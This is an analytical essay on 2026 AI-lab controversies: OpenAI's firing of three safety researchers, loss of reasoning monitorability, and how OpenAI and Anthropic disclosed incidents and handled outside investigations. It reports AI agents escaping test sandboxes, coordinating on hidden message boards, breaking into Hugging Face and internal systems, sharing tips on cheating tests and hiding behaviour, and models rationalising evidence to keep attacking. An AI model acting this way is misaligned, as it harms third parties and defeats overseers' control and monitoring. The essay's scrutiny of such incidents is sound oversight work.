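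A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at the company. The next day, OpenAI said the researchers had broken "clear policies" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

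On October 22 the *Wall Street Journal* published the most specific details so far. It reported that at meetings in September, OpenAI's security staff told the three to unlock their own phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to a summary of the newspaper's account in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), they were suspected of passing details of OpenAI's model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. Some of them had set their messages to him to disappear. OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the firings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

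### What each researcher says

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says the company's head of safety told him they no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Forlini quotes him as replying, "Talking to METR was my job." Korbak and colleagues add that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the work, and that he tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

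This does not fully answer the allegation, because OpenAI could accept that talking to METR was Korbak's job and still object to what he told METR or how he sent it. But if the rules were changing from week to week, he may have broken one that nobody had clearly explained to him.

Wang says OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company gave her access to help with recruiting, and she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox, mixed with her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. OpenAI could check most of this account against its own records of the requests. Firing her for this alone would be very harsh if the records support her account, but not if they show that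 she opened many messages over a long period.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. Korbak and colleagues write that he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to Free Press Journal, he has said that OpenAI fired him for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations". The quoted phrase may be the company's wording or his summary of it. He also believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

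In their letter, the three also mention a rumour that they had shared a "board-level memo". They say OpenAI never raised this with them and that the rumour is based on a mistaken assumption, but they do not describe the memo or the mistake.

OpenAI has not said publicly which rules the three broke, what information they mishandled or who received it. The researchers have said more about their reasons than about their messages. Their letter, written two weeks before the *Journal*'s report, does not mention Signal or Greenblatt, so it does not explain why messages to an outside researcher were set to disappear. There may be an innocent reason, since many people use that setting by default. But the messages may no longer exist to show whether the three did anything wrong.

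### The leak about Astra

The investigation reportedly began after The Information, a technology news site, published an article on September 1 about OpenAI's Astra model. According to Free Press Journal, the article described a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find its source.

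The three deny being the source and say they don't know who was. They also argue they had no motive, because the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits for designs that people cannot monitor. That makes the denial more believable, though someone with the same goals could have leaked in the hope that public pressure would stop OpenAI. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of leaking to The Information. If one of them gave Greenblatt design details without permission, that would also be a leak, even if he told nobody else.

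The public had good reason to want the information, because a lab that relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehavior has a weaker safeguard when that reasoning is less readable. Korbak and colleagues confirm part of the concern by mentioning that Korbak had looked for the cause of a drop in monitorability in "Astra-class models". They also quote OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying publicly that this kind of monitorability was fragile and getting worse.

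The same leak could make the underlying problem harder to solve. Suppose two labs are discussing a promise to use only designs that people can monitor. If both use such designs, each gets a benefit of 4. If only one does, it falls behind and gets 0. A lab that switches to a less readable design gets 3 whatever its rival does. Sticking to monitorable designs is worthwhile only for a lab that is more than 75% confident its rival will do the same, since 0.75 × 4 = 3.

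Suppose one lab is 85% confident that its rival will hold back, and then reads that the rival has already built a less readable model. If its confidence falls to 60%, holding back is worth only 2.4, less than the expected 3 from switching, so it switches. Even if its confidence stayed at 85%, the article could still lead it to switch. By reporting that the new design improves performance, the article might raise the expected value of switching to 3.5. The lab would then need to be 87.5% confident to hold back.

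Leaks can also make the talks harder, because a lab that expects its remarks to appear in the press will send people who say less and may refuse to let its engineers attend. These problems would not have justified keeping the public ignorant about Astra. OpenAI could have avoided some of the damage by announcing the loss of monitorability itself, without describing the design, and explaining it to the other companies at the same time.

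### Was OpenAI enforcing a rule or punishing outside contact?

The two explanations overlap, because a company can use a real breach as an excuse to remove someone it considers troublesome. Asking how OpenAI would have treated another employee who did the same thing helps separate them. If it was enforcing a rule, it would have fired anyone who handled information that way. If it was punishing outside contact, it would have overlooked the conduct or given a warning to an employee who pushed less for outside scrutiny.

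The table gives rough guesses at how likely each known fact would be under each explanation. A ratio above 1 favours enforcement and one below 1 favours punishment.

| Known fact | If OpenAI was enforcing a rule | If OpenAI was punishing outside contact | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The investigation followed a leak to the press | 70% | 50% | 1.4 |
| Some of the three used disappearing messages with an outside researcher | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
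| All three had pushed for monitorability and outside scrutiny | 40% | 90% | 0.44 |
| OpenAI did not publicly describe the conduct | 80% | 95% | 0.84 |
| OpenAI said afterwards that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

The five ratios multiply to about 0.98, so someone who started out 50% confident that OpenAI was enforcing a rule would end up just under 50%. The individual rows matter more than this total, because other people's guesses will differ and the facts are not fully independent.

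Disappearing messages are weak evidence. People who work on AI safety often use private apps to talk to colleagues at other organisations, so such messages would be fairly common even among staff who had leaked nothing. OpenAI's silence about the details is also weak evidence, because employers rarely discuss individual dismissals for fear of lawsuits, and a full description of the mishandled information might reveal it.

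OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors suggest that it did not want to end scrutiny altogether. But a lab might welcome outsiders working under a contract it negotiated and still dislike employees talking to outsiders informally. As of October 23, OpenAI had also not given a date for announcing the contracts.

The row for the researchers' record of campaigning affects the result most, and people could reasonably disagree about its estimate. Staff who want more outside scrutiny also talk to more outsiders, so they have more chances to break an information rule. If nearly everyone at OpenAI with extensive outside contacts shared the three researchers' views, even an impartial investigation would probably have caught people like them. Raising the 40% in that row to 70% would raise the probability of the enforcement explanation to about 63%.

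It seems unlikely that the staff were fired for their opinions alone. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on "pacing" AI development, so a company that wanted to punish people for supporting caution would have had hundreds to choose from. If the firings were punishment, the staff's contact with outsiders is a more plausible reason.

Wang's case doesn't fit either explanation well, because opening an executive's email has nothing to do with outside contact. OpenAI may have discovered a separate breach while searching for a leak, or it may have wanted to remove her and used the best reason it could find. Which is more likely depends largely on whether her account of the email is accurate.

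A third possibility is that OpenAI became stricter after the Astra article and judged the summer's conduct by the autumn's standards. The letter hints at this when it says that norms inside the company may be shifting. In that case, OpenAI would have treated everyone alike and not meant to punish safety work, but it would have fired people for breaking a rule they could not have followed. Aschenbrenner also said that sharing documents with outside researchers was normal at the time. If OpenAI's rules on such sharing were unclear in April 2024, it had 30 months to write clearer ones before it fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

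The investigation's written findings would be the best evidence of whether the dismissals were enforcement or punishment, if they gave the wording and date of each rule, what each person did and when, and whether a manager had approved it. If the findings showed that a clear rule came first and nobody had permission to break it, and such findings were nine times as likely under enforcement as under punishment, belief in enforcement would rise from 50% to 90%. Equally strong findings for punishment would lower it to 10%. A reader would also need to know how OpenAI had treated other employees who used Signal with outside researchers to rule out selective punishment.

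Instead of publishing the findings, OpenAI could let an independent reviewer read them and announce only whether each rule existed before the conduct and whether the company had applied it to others. The letter's recipients include the board's Safety and Security Committee, which could ask for such a review. The sensitivity of Astra's design would be a weak reason to refuse, because the reviewer could answer both questions without mentioning the design.

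### How unclear rules silence people

A chilling effect occurs when people stop doing things they are allowed to do because they fear punishment. Before the 2026 firings, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what staff could publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

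Uncertainty about the rules can be enough to stop safety staff from consulting outside experts. Suppose a researcher would lose $1 million in unvested shares if she were fired, and she wants to ask an expert at METR whether a test result looks wrong. If a clear rule permits the conversation, she risks nothing. If the rule is vague and she thinks there is a 1-in-200 chance of being fired for the conversation, its expected cost to her is $5,000. Most of the benefit would go to other people, so she may well keep her doubts to herself, even though no rule forbids her to speak.

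Seeing colleagues dismissed over confidential information makes talking about work seem riskier. If an employee now thinks a conversation has a 1 in 20 chance of getting her fired, and losing her job would cost her $1 million, the conversation has an expected cost of $50,000. The most cautious employees will stop having these conversations first, and they may be the ones least likely to reveal anything harmful. Reckless employees who were already willing to break the rules have less reason to change.

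OpenAI's description of the firings probably made this worse. Staff who read the public statement that three people "mishandled sensitive information" would know that they could be fired for the same thing, but not what it covered. If the company had announced that nobody may discuss model designs in disappearing messages, staff could have avoided doing that and carried on with everything else. OpenAI also sent an internal memo after the letter appeared, which may have given employees clearer guidance than the public statement did.

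The three researchers may have added to the fear themselves. Wang wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why", although she and Korbak say OpenAI did give them a reason. If OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable rule, her warning will have discouraged people who were in no danger.

Nobody has published a measurement of the effect at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues, who no longer work there, say they are worried that their former coworkers have become afraid, but frightened employees are unlikely to say so publicly. It would be better evidence if staff were asking outside experts fewer questions, though OpenAI would have to count the questions, and the number could also fall because a project had ended.

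The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such a rule would need to name the information that must never leave the company, the channels staff may use to share other information, and a person who can approve unusual requests quickly. It should also distinguish honest mistakes that employees report at once from those they hide. Without that distinction, someone in the position Wang describes would have a reason to close the email and tell nobody.

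### Safety work also needs confidentiality

OpenAI can fairly reply that safety researchers handle some of its most dangerous information. They study how models evade monitoring, for example, and a list of those methods would help anyone who wanted to misuse a model. EconoTimes reports that after METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, OpenAI told METR that it had patched those affecting the live system, though METR had not checked this. An employee who described the weaknesses to a friend before they were fixed could have done serious harm, even with good intentions.

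The company also had recent reasons to worry about spying. Weeks before the firings, authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal. After that, a security team would want to know why messages that may have discussed model designs had been set to disappear, since it cannot check what information left the company if the only record has been deleted.

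Tolerating leaks can weaken safety work too. A lab that cannot trust its safety staff to keep secrets may not show them new models until late in development, when the design is harder to change. It may also give outside evaluators less access, so an employee who goes around the agreed channels can make the lab harder for everyone to check.

The three researchers accept much of this. They say that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents and that the Astra leak damaged work they cared about, so they are not defending a general right to disclose. They disagree with OpenAI about which conversations the rules allowed in the summer of 2026.

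The need for confidentiality therefore justifies strict rules, but not vague ones, and it does not show that firing was the right penalty for each person. A lab can protect its designs by giving staff an approved app that keeps records, warning them after a first minor breach and dismissing only people who knowingly give away secrets. If OpenAI's evidence shows that the three knowingly gave away secrets, most outside critics would probably accept its decision, but so far it has asked them to trust it without seeing that evidence.

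## How openly have labs reported their own safety failures?

OpenAI and Anthropic now announce some serious failures within days of recognising them, and in 2026 both published long accounts of how their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. But both took longer to notice those failures than to announce them, and OpenAI said nothing publicly about at least two other incidents until journalists found out. An announcement is also better evidence of integrity when nobody outside the lab already knew about the failure, because the lab could have kept it secret.

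### Two earlier cases at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. The *New York Times* made this public in July 2024 and reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the board, and told the staff in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

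An AI lab has more reason to disclose such a breach than an ordinary company, which might reasonably keep it quiet because customers are usually the people who need a warning. People who rely on a lab's safety promises also need to know whether it can protect its technology from thieves. In July 2023 OpenAI signed the White House commitments, which included a promise to protect model weights. It had broken no promise by keeping the breach quiet, and the hacker apparently took no weights, but anyone judging the new promise would have wanted to know that an outsider had recently got past the company's security.

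Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote his memo to the board about OpenAI's security after this breach. The company told the newspaper that it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined.

Telling a company's board about safety matters protects the public only if the information is accurate, and some former OpenAI directors say theirs was not. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and he returned within days. Helen Toner, who had voted to remove him, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. In one case, according to Keach Hagey's 2025 book about Altman, *The Optimist*, he told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three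 additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed Altman's dismissal and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Altman could still have misinformed the board about safety, even if it fired him for other reasons. OpenAI published a summary of the review but not the full findings. Because Toner had reason to justify a failed decision and OpenAI had reason to defend its chief executive, the panel's approval records would be better evidence than either side's statements.

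### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their isolated environment, coordinated without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
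| June 27 | A security alert goes off; on-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service; tests resume two days later |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
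| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff reveal at a security conference that the agents' misbehaviour began in May |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face was the first to find the breach of its systems. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI initially thought it might be one of the victims. It told Hugging Face on the same day it linked the attack to its own agents, and told the public the next day.

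OpenAI made its announcement quickly, but Hugging Face would probably have traced the incident to OpenAI anyway. By July 20, Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's integrity.

### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary in its first statement, on July 21. It said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July 19 alert, but OpenAI did not mention the signs that staff had missed in May and June. Fortune (2026) reported that two days after the statement, Greg Brockman, the company's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, saying the investigation was still under way.

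On July 28 OpenAI added seven bullet points to the statement. It explained that the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. It added that no model planned for release had taken part in breaking into Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that another unreleased model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The July statement was still accurate because it covered only the attack on Hugging Face, but it could easily have reassured readers too much.

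OpenAI also revised its explanation of why the agents broke in. In July it said they had done so to get the answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, many agents had found the right answers days earlier but carried on because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found them.

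The starting date in OpenAI's account changed more than any other detail. In July, OpenAI described an escape during a single test. After the company's conference talk in August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the agents had used a secret message board throughout May and June, and that staff didn't notice for weeks. It also reported that the agents broke out again, undetected, two days after staff cleaned up the affected system. On August 26, OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had seen some of this activity in late May.

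Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that revisions like these do not mean public reporting has failed, because dated corrections, unlike silent changes, preserve a record of what a company knew at each stage. OpenAI dated its July updates, but it was less careful when it revised its explanation of the agents' motive. The August blog post gives the new explanation without saying that the July one was incomplete.

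### What the August report added and left out

The most damaging new fact was how on-call staff handled the alert of June 27. They had worked out that agents in a hacking test were using an internal service as a message board, but advised that nobody needed to stop the test. According to the same report, the message board's existence was not apparent to the leaders who dealt with the outage eight days later. Both statements can be true if the on-call staff's findings never reached those leaders. OpenAI does not explain how that could have happened, although it says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

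The alert does not appear in the 16-entry timeline in OpenAI's blog post. The blog post and the technical report also differ in how much blame OpenAI accepts. The blog post says some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while the technical report says they "could have".

Other additions showed how serious the incident was. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI also disclosed that it had run these tests without its monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. These disclosures reflect poorly on OpenAI's competence, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) could base a critical headline on OpenAI's own words.

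In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI's report did not include the prompt that set the agents their task, and that the company did not respond when Fortune asked about it. The report also contained no code and none of the agents' actual messages, only a hypothetical example. Hugging Face's slightly shorter report, published a month earlier, included both code and evidence from its systems.

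The complaint about messages is only partly fair, because OpenAI quoted several real ones in its blog post. The missing prompt matters more because it would show whether OpenAI had told the agents which systems were off limits, and so how far they had disobeyed. However, OpenAI did let outside investigators look into the agents' instructions.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood joined them under contract. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. METR accepted no payment but used about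 $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material the three saw dated from July 7 or later. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13, in which they eventually gained administrator access to a cluster of the company's computers.

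Within those dates, the two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- how they worked together;
- whether the design of the test contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI added the last question. It is a sensible one, though finding the test at fault would also make the models look better.

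The investigators could not assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. Their scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. Wijk and colleagues therefore checked the agents' actions but not OpenAI's. For example, the June 27 alert fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covered the decision to let the test continue.

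OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, with their unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. About 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Many transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack.

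The investigators could not run the research prototype that caused most of the damage. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI also had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private version. OpenAI limited them to 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and they paraphrased some of the others. That reason is believable, because rivals can train their own models on a model's raw reasoning. Readers have to trust that each paraphrase is faithful, though the investigators state at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

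METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admit that these considerations affected their judgment calls while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their factual claims and conclusions.

### Is an air-crash investigation a fair comparison?

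Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said OpenAI's terms had made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane-crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have days to read thousands of pages of logs (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The wreckage comparison is too strong, because OpenAI had kept the prototype and many of the records. But the three investigators could not run the prototype, so it was not much more useful to them than if it no longer existed.

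Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, made the comparison more carefully in the *Guardian*. As Common Dreams reports, they accepted that the breach was less severe than a plane crash, but pointed out that, as far as they knew, nobody had examined it without OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and work with groups such as METR.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that concerns about intellectual property shouldn't keep inspectors from examining AI systems. She points out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

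American air-crash investigators also rely on help from the manufacturer's engineers, but a federal agency decides what to investigate, and the manufacturer cannot edit the agency's conclusions. OpenAI's control over the dates, questions and redactions was therefore a bigger problem than its involvement.

METR's defence is that the realistic alternative was worse. No American law required OpenAI to let anyone in or to publish so much detail, as Platformer noted. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming, that the company provided more data when asked, and that bringing in outsiders while its own inquiry was still running set an excellent precedent. (OpenAI later fired two employees who had worked on the investigation.)

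David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, sees the same facts as the problem. He told Nolan that METR's access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion and that METR wants to stay in the company's good graces. He would prefer dozens of investigators who have no relationship to the company and as much time as they need.

Both arguments are sound, because METR's report can be much better than nothing and still much worse than an independent inquiry. The report is most reliable on what the agents did, since the investigators had thousands of records to check. Its praise of OpenAI calls for more caution, because a wish to keep labs cooperating would most affect tone and emphasis.

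### The incident OpenAI did not announce

In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a little-used German programming wiki. Nolan writes that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the site over roughly two months. The agents used it to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour from people. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to the company, which suggests that its staff had found out.

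Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks but that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not fully answer the claim about executives. The company did not say when it learned of the incident.

OpenAI said in its defence that the wiki incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. This defence has some merit, since anyone may edit the wiki, so the agents had not broken into it, and the harm was far smaller than at Hugging Face. OpenAI also sent a report to the European Commission, although the Commission would not say when it arrived.

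But OpenAI had several chances to mention the wiki. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, it refused to answer. If the employees are right about when OpenAI knew, it could also have mentioned the wiki in its August report, which would have helped readers see that the agents' behaviour was not confined to one test.

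The wiki incident is a better test of OpenAI's openness than the Hugging Face incident because no outside company was about to trace an attack back to OpenAI. This time, OpenAI stayed silent. After Reuters published the story, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such information and promised a framework within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

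### Anthropic's incidents

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a system card that its model Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a restricted test environment, as Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) describes. The researchers had told the model to try to escape, so the escape itself was not a surprise. But the model also published details of the escape online, and the researcher in charge learned of the breach from an unexpected email.

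Anthropic found the more serious cases after an OpenAI announcement prompted it to check its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the check on July 23, two days after the announcement, and stopped all such tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic began notifying the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

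The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach by July 30 had noticed anything. Anthropic could probably have kept the incidents secret, so its disclosure is better evidence of integrity than OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Disclosure was still easier than it would have been a month earlier, because OpenAI had already taken most of the bad publicity and Anthropic could present its own incidents as milder.

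In a list of differences from OpenAI's case, Anthropic stressed that its models had used an internet connection left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's had found a new security flaw. It described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had mostly done what people asked and had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation.

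On September 9, Anthropic withdrew much of that reassurance. Further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied only on Claude's own account to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

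Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its July search had missed. That search relied on AI agents and did not pick up one set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR's outside investigation, which was still under way. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic could have avoided part of the correction with more care. It had already reported in July that Mythos 5 at one point recognised that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, then talked itself out of the idea. That was a reason to doubt the simpler explanation. Anthropic says it was in a hurry to disclose, which is a fair excuse for leaving things out but a weaker one for presenting its explanation with confidence.

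### Comparing the disclosures

Integrity affects how quickly a lab tells people about a failure more than how quickly it notices one, which depends mostly on competence.

| Incident | Time to notice | Time from noticing to disclosure | Who told the public first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's forum | Unknown | More than a year | The *New York Times* |
| OpenAI's agents misbehaving in training | About two weeks | About ten weeks | OpenAI |
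| Attack on Hugging Face | Nine days | One day | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| German wiki | Unknown | Weeks, according to employees | Reuters |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Up to nearly four months | Six days | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's January incident | About seven months | One to six weeks | Anthropic |

OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack much sooner than Anthropic noticed its own incidents, though Hugging Face's announcement had given OpenAI a reason to look. Anthropic has the better record of disclosing things people did not already know. OpenAI has also volunteered bad news, including that one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May.

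Neither company's account is complete. Anthropic published the transcript of its most worrying incident, so outsiders can check its interpretation against the model's reasoning. They cannot do this with the 30 short passages OpenAI published. But Anthropic did not name the organisations its models attacked, and in July it held back the other transcripts to protect those organisations. OpenAI published more than Anthropic did about its own staff's failures, including the advice to let the test continue after the June alert.

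Anthropic handled corrections better than OpenAI. It said which of its earlier claims was wrong and why, even though the correction made its models look worse. OpenAI mostly added facts without revisiting its earlier statements, so readers had to compare the documents to find out what had changed.

The clearest difference is in outside checking. On July 28, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published its view of what a thorough investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises that view.

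| What METR recommended | What OpenAI provided | What Anthropic announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | Access to the relevant models, under discussion in July |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from one week | Wide access, including to transcripts from outside the incidents' dates |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Interviews in which staff may share confidential information |
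| Searches of training data | None; training was out of scope | Not stated |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |

Anthropic's terms are much closer to METR's recommendations than OpenAI's are. Anthropic agreed to its terms after critics had attacked OpenAI's, so the difference may partly reflect what it learned from OpenAI's experience. Its task was also less urgent, because its incidents were months old, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened when the investigators arrived.

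Labs that have reported less are harder to judge. In May 2026 METR published a review of 44 incidents in which AI agents had acted against their users' intentions. It used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the problem extends beyond the two companies that have written most about it. xAI did not contribute. Anthropic urged other labs to search their own records as it had, but a lab that never searches can truthfully say it knows of no incidents. If the public treats each new report as proof that the lab publishing it is unusually careless, other labs will have less reason to search.

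## Can outside evaluators vouch for evidence the public cannot see?

An independent evaluator can read what a lab won't publish and tell the public its conclusions. This helps only to the extent that readers trust the evaluator, since most still can't check the evidence. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic required a lot of this trust. METR published its conclusion about how much faster Anthropic's research had become, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

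### Between the lab and the public

Some outside evaluators see much more of a lab's evidence than others. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether the test results could be trusted. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading. A checklist depends on the lab's honesty, but it forces the lab to make specific statements that could later prove false.

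For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed one Anthropic employee, and could test the model for ten business days. An embedded evaluator sees more because it works inside the company and can follow up on anything that looks odd.

METR took no fee for the Mythos 5.1 work or the November assessment. It does accept access to models and free use of them from AI companies, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A lab unhappy with METR's findings therefore has no fee to withhold, but it could withdraw the access METR needs to do its job.

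In the United States and Britain, outside evaluators' access depends on the lab's consent. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute tests models before release, but Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. Anthropic has limited its own freedom somewhat by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But it could replace METR with another evaluator and still keep that pledge.

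An evaluator that fears losing access may be too lenient, which makes its reassurances less informative but not necessarily its warnings. Suppose you think a lab is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If a fearless evaluator would clear 90% of safe labs and 20% of unsafe ones, its clearance should raise your confidence that the lab is safe from 50% to about 82%. A timid evaluator might clear 95% of safe labs and 50% of unsafe ones, so its clearance should raise your confidence to only about 66%. A warning from either evaluator should make you about 90% confident that the lab is unsafe.

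### What Anthropic can and cannot block

Until the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had a great deal of control over what METR published about it. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, though METR signed off on the final text. It could also veto or redact a review of how its August risk report handled misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers know this only because METR told them.

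In mid-October, METR published its approach to risk assessment. Its redaction rules let METR disclose whether a company used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-person team has company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

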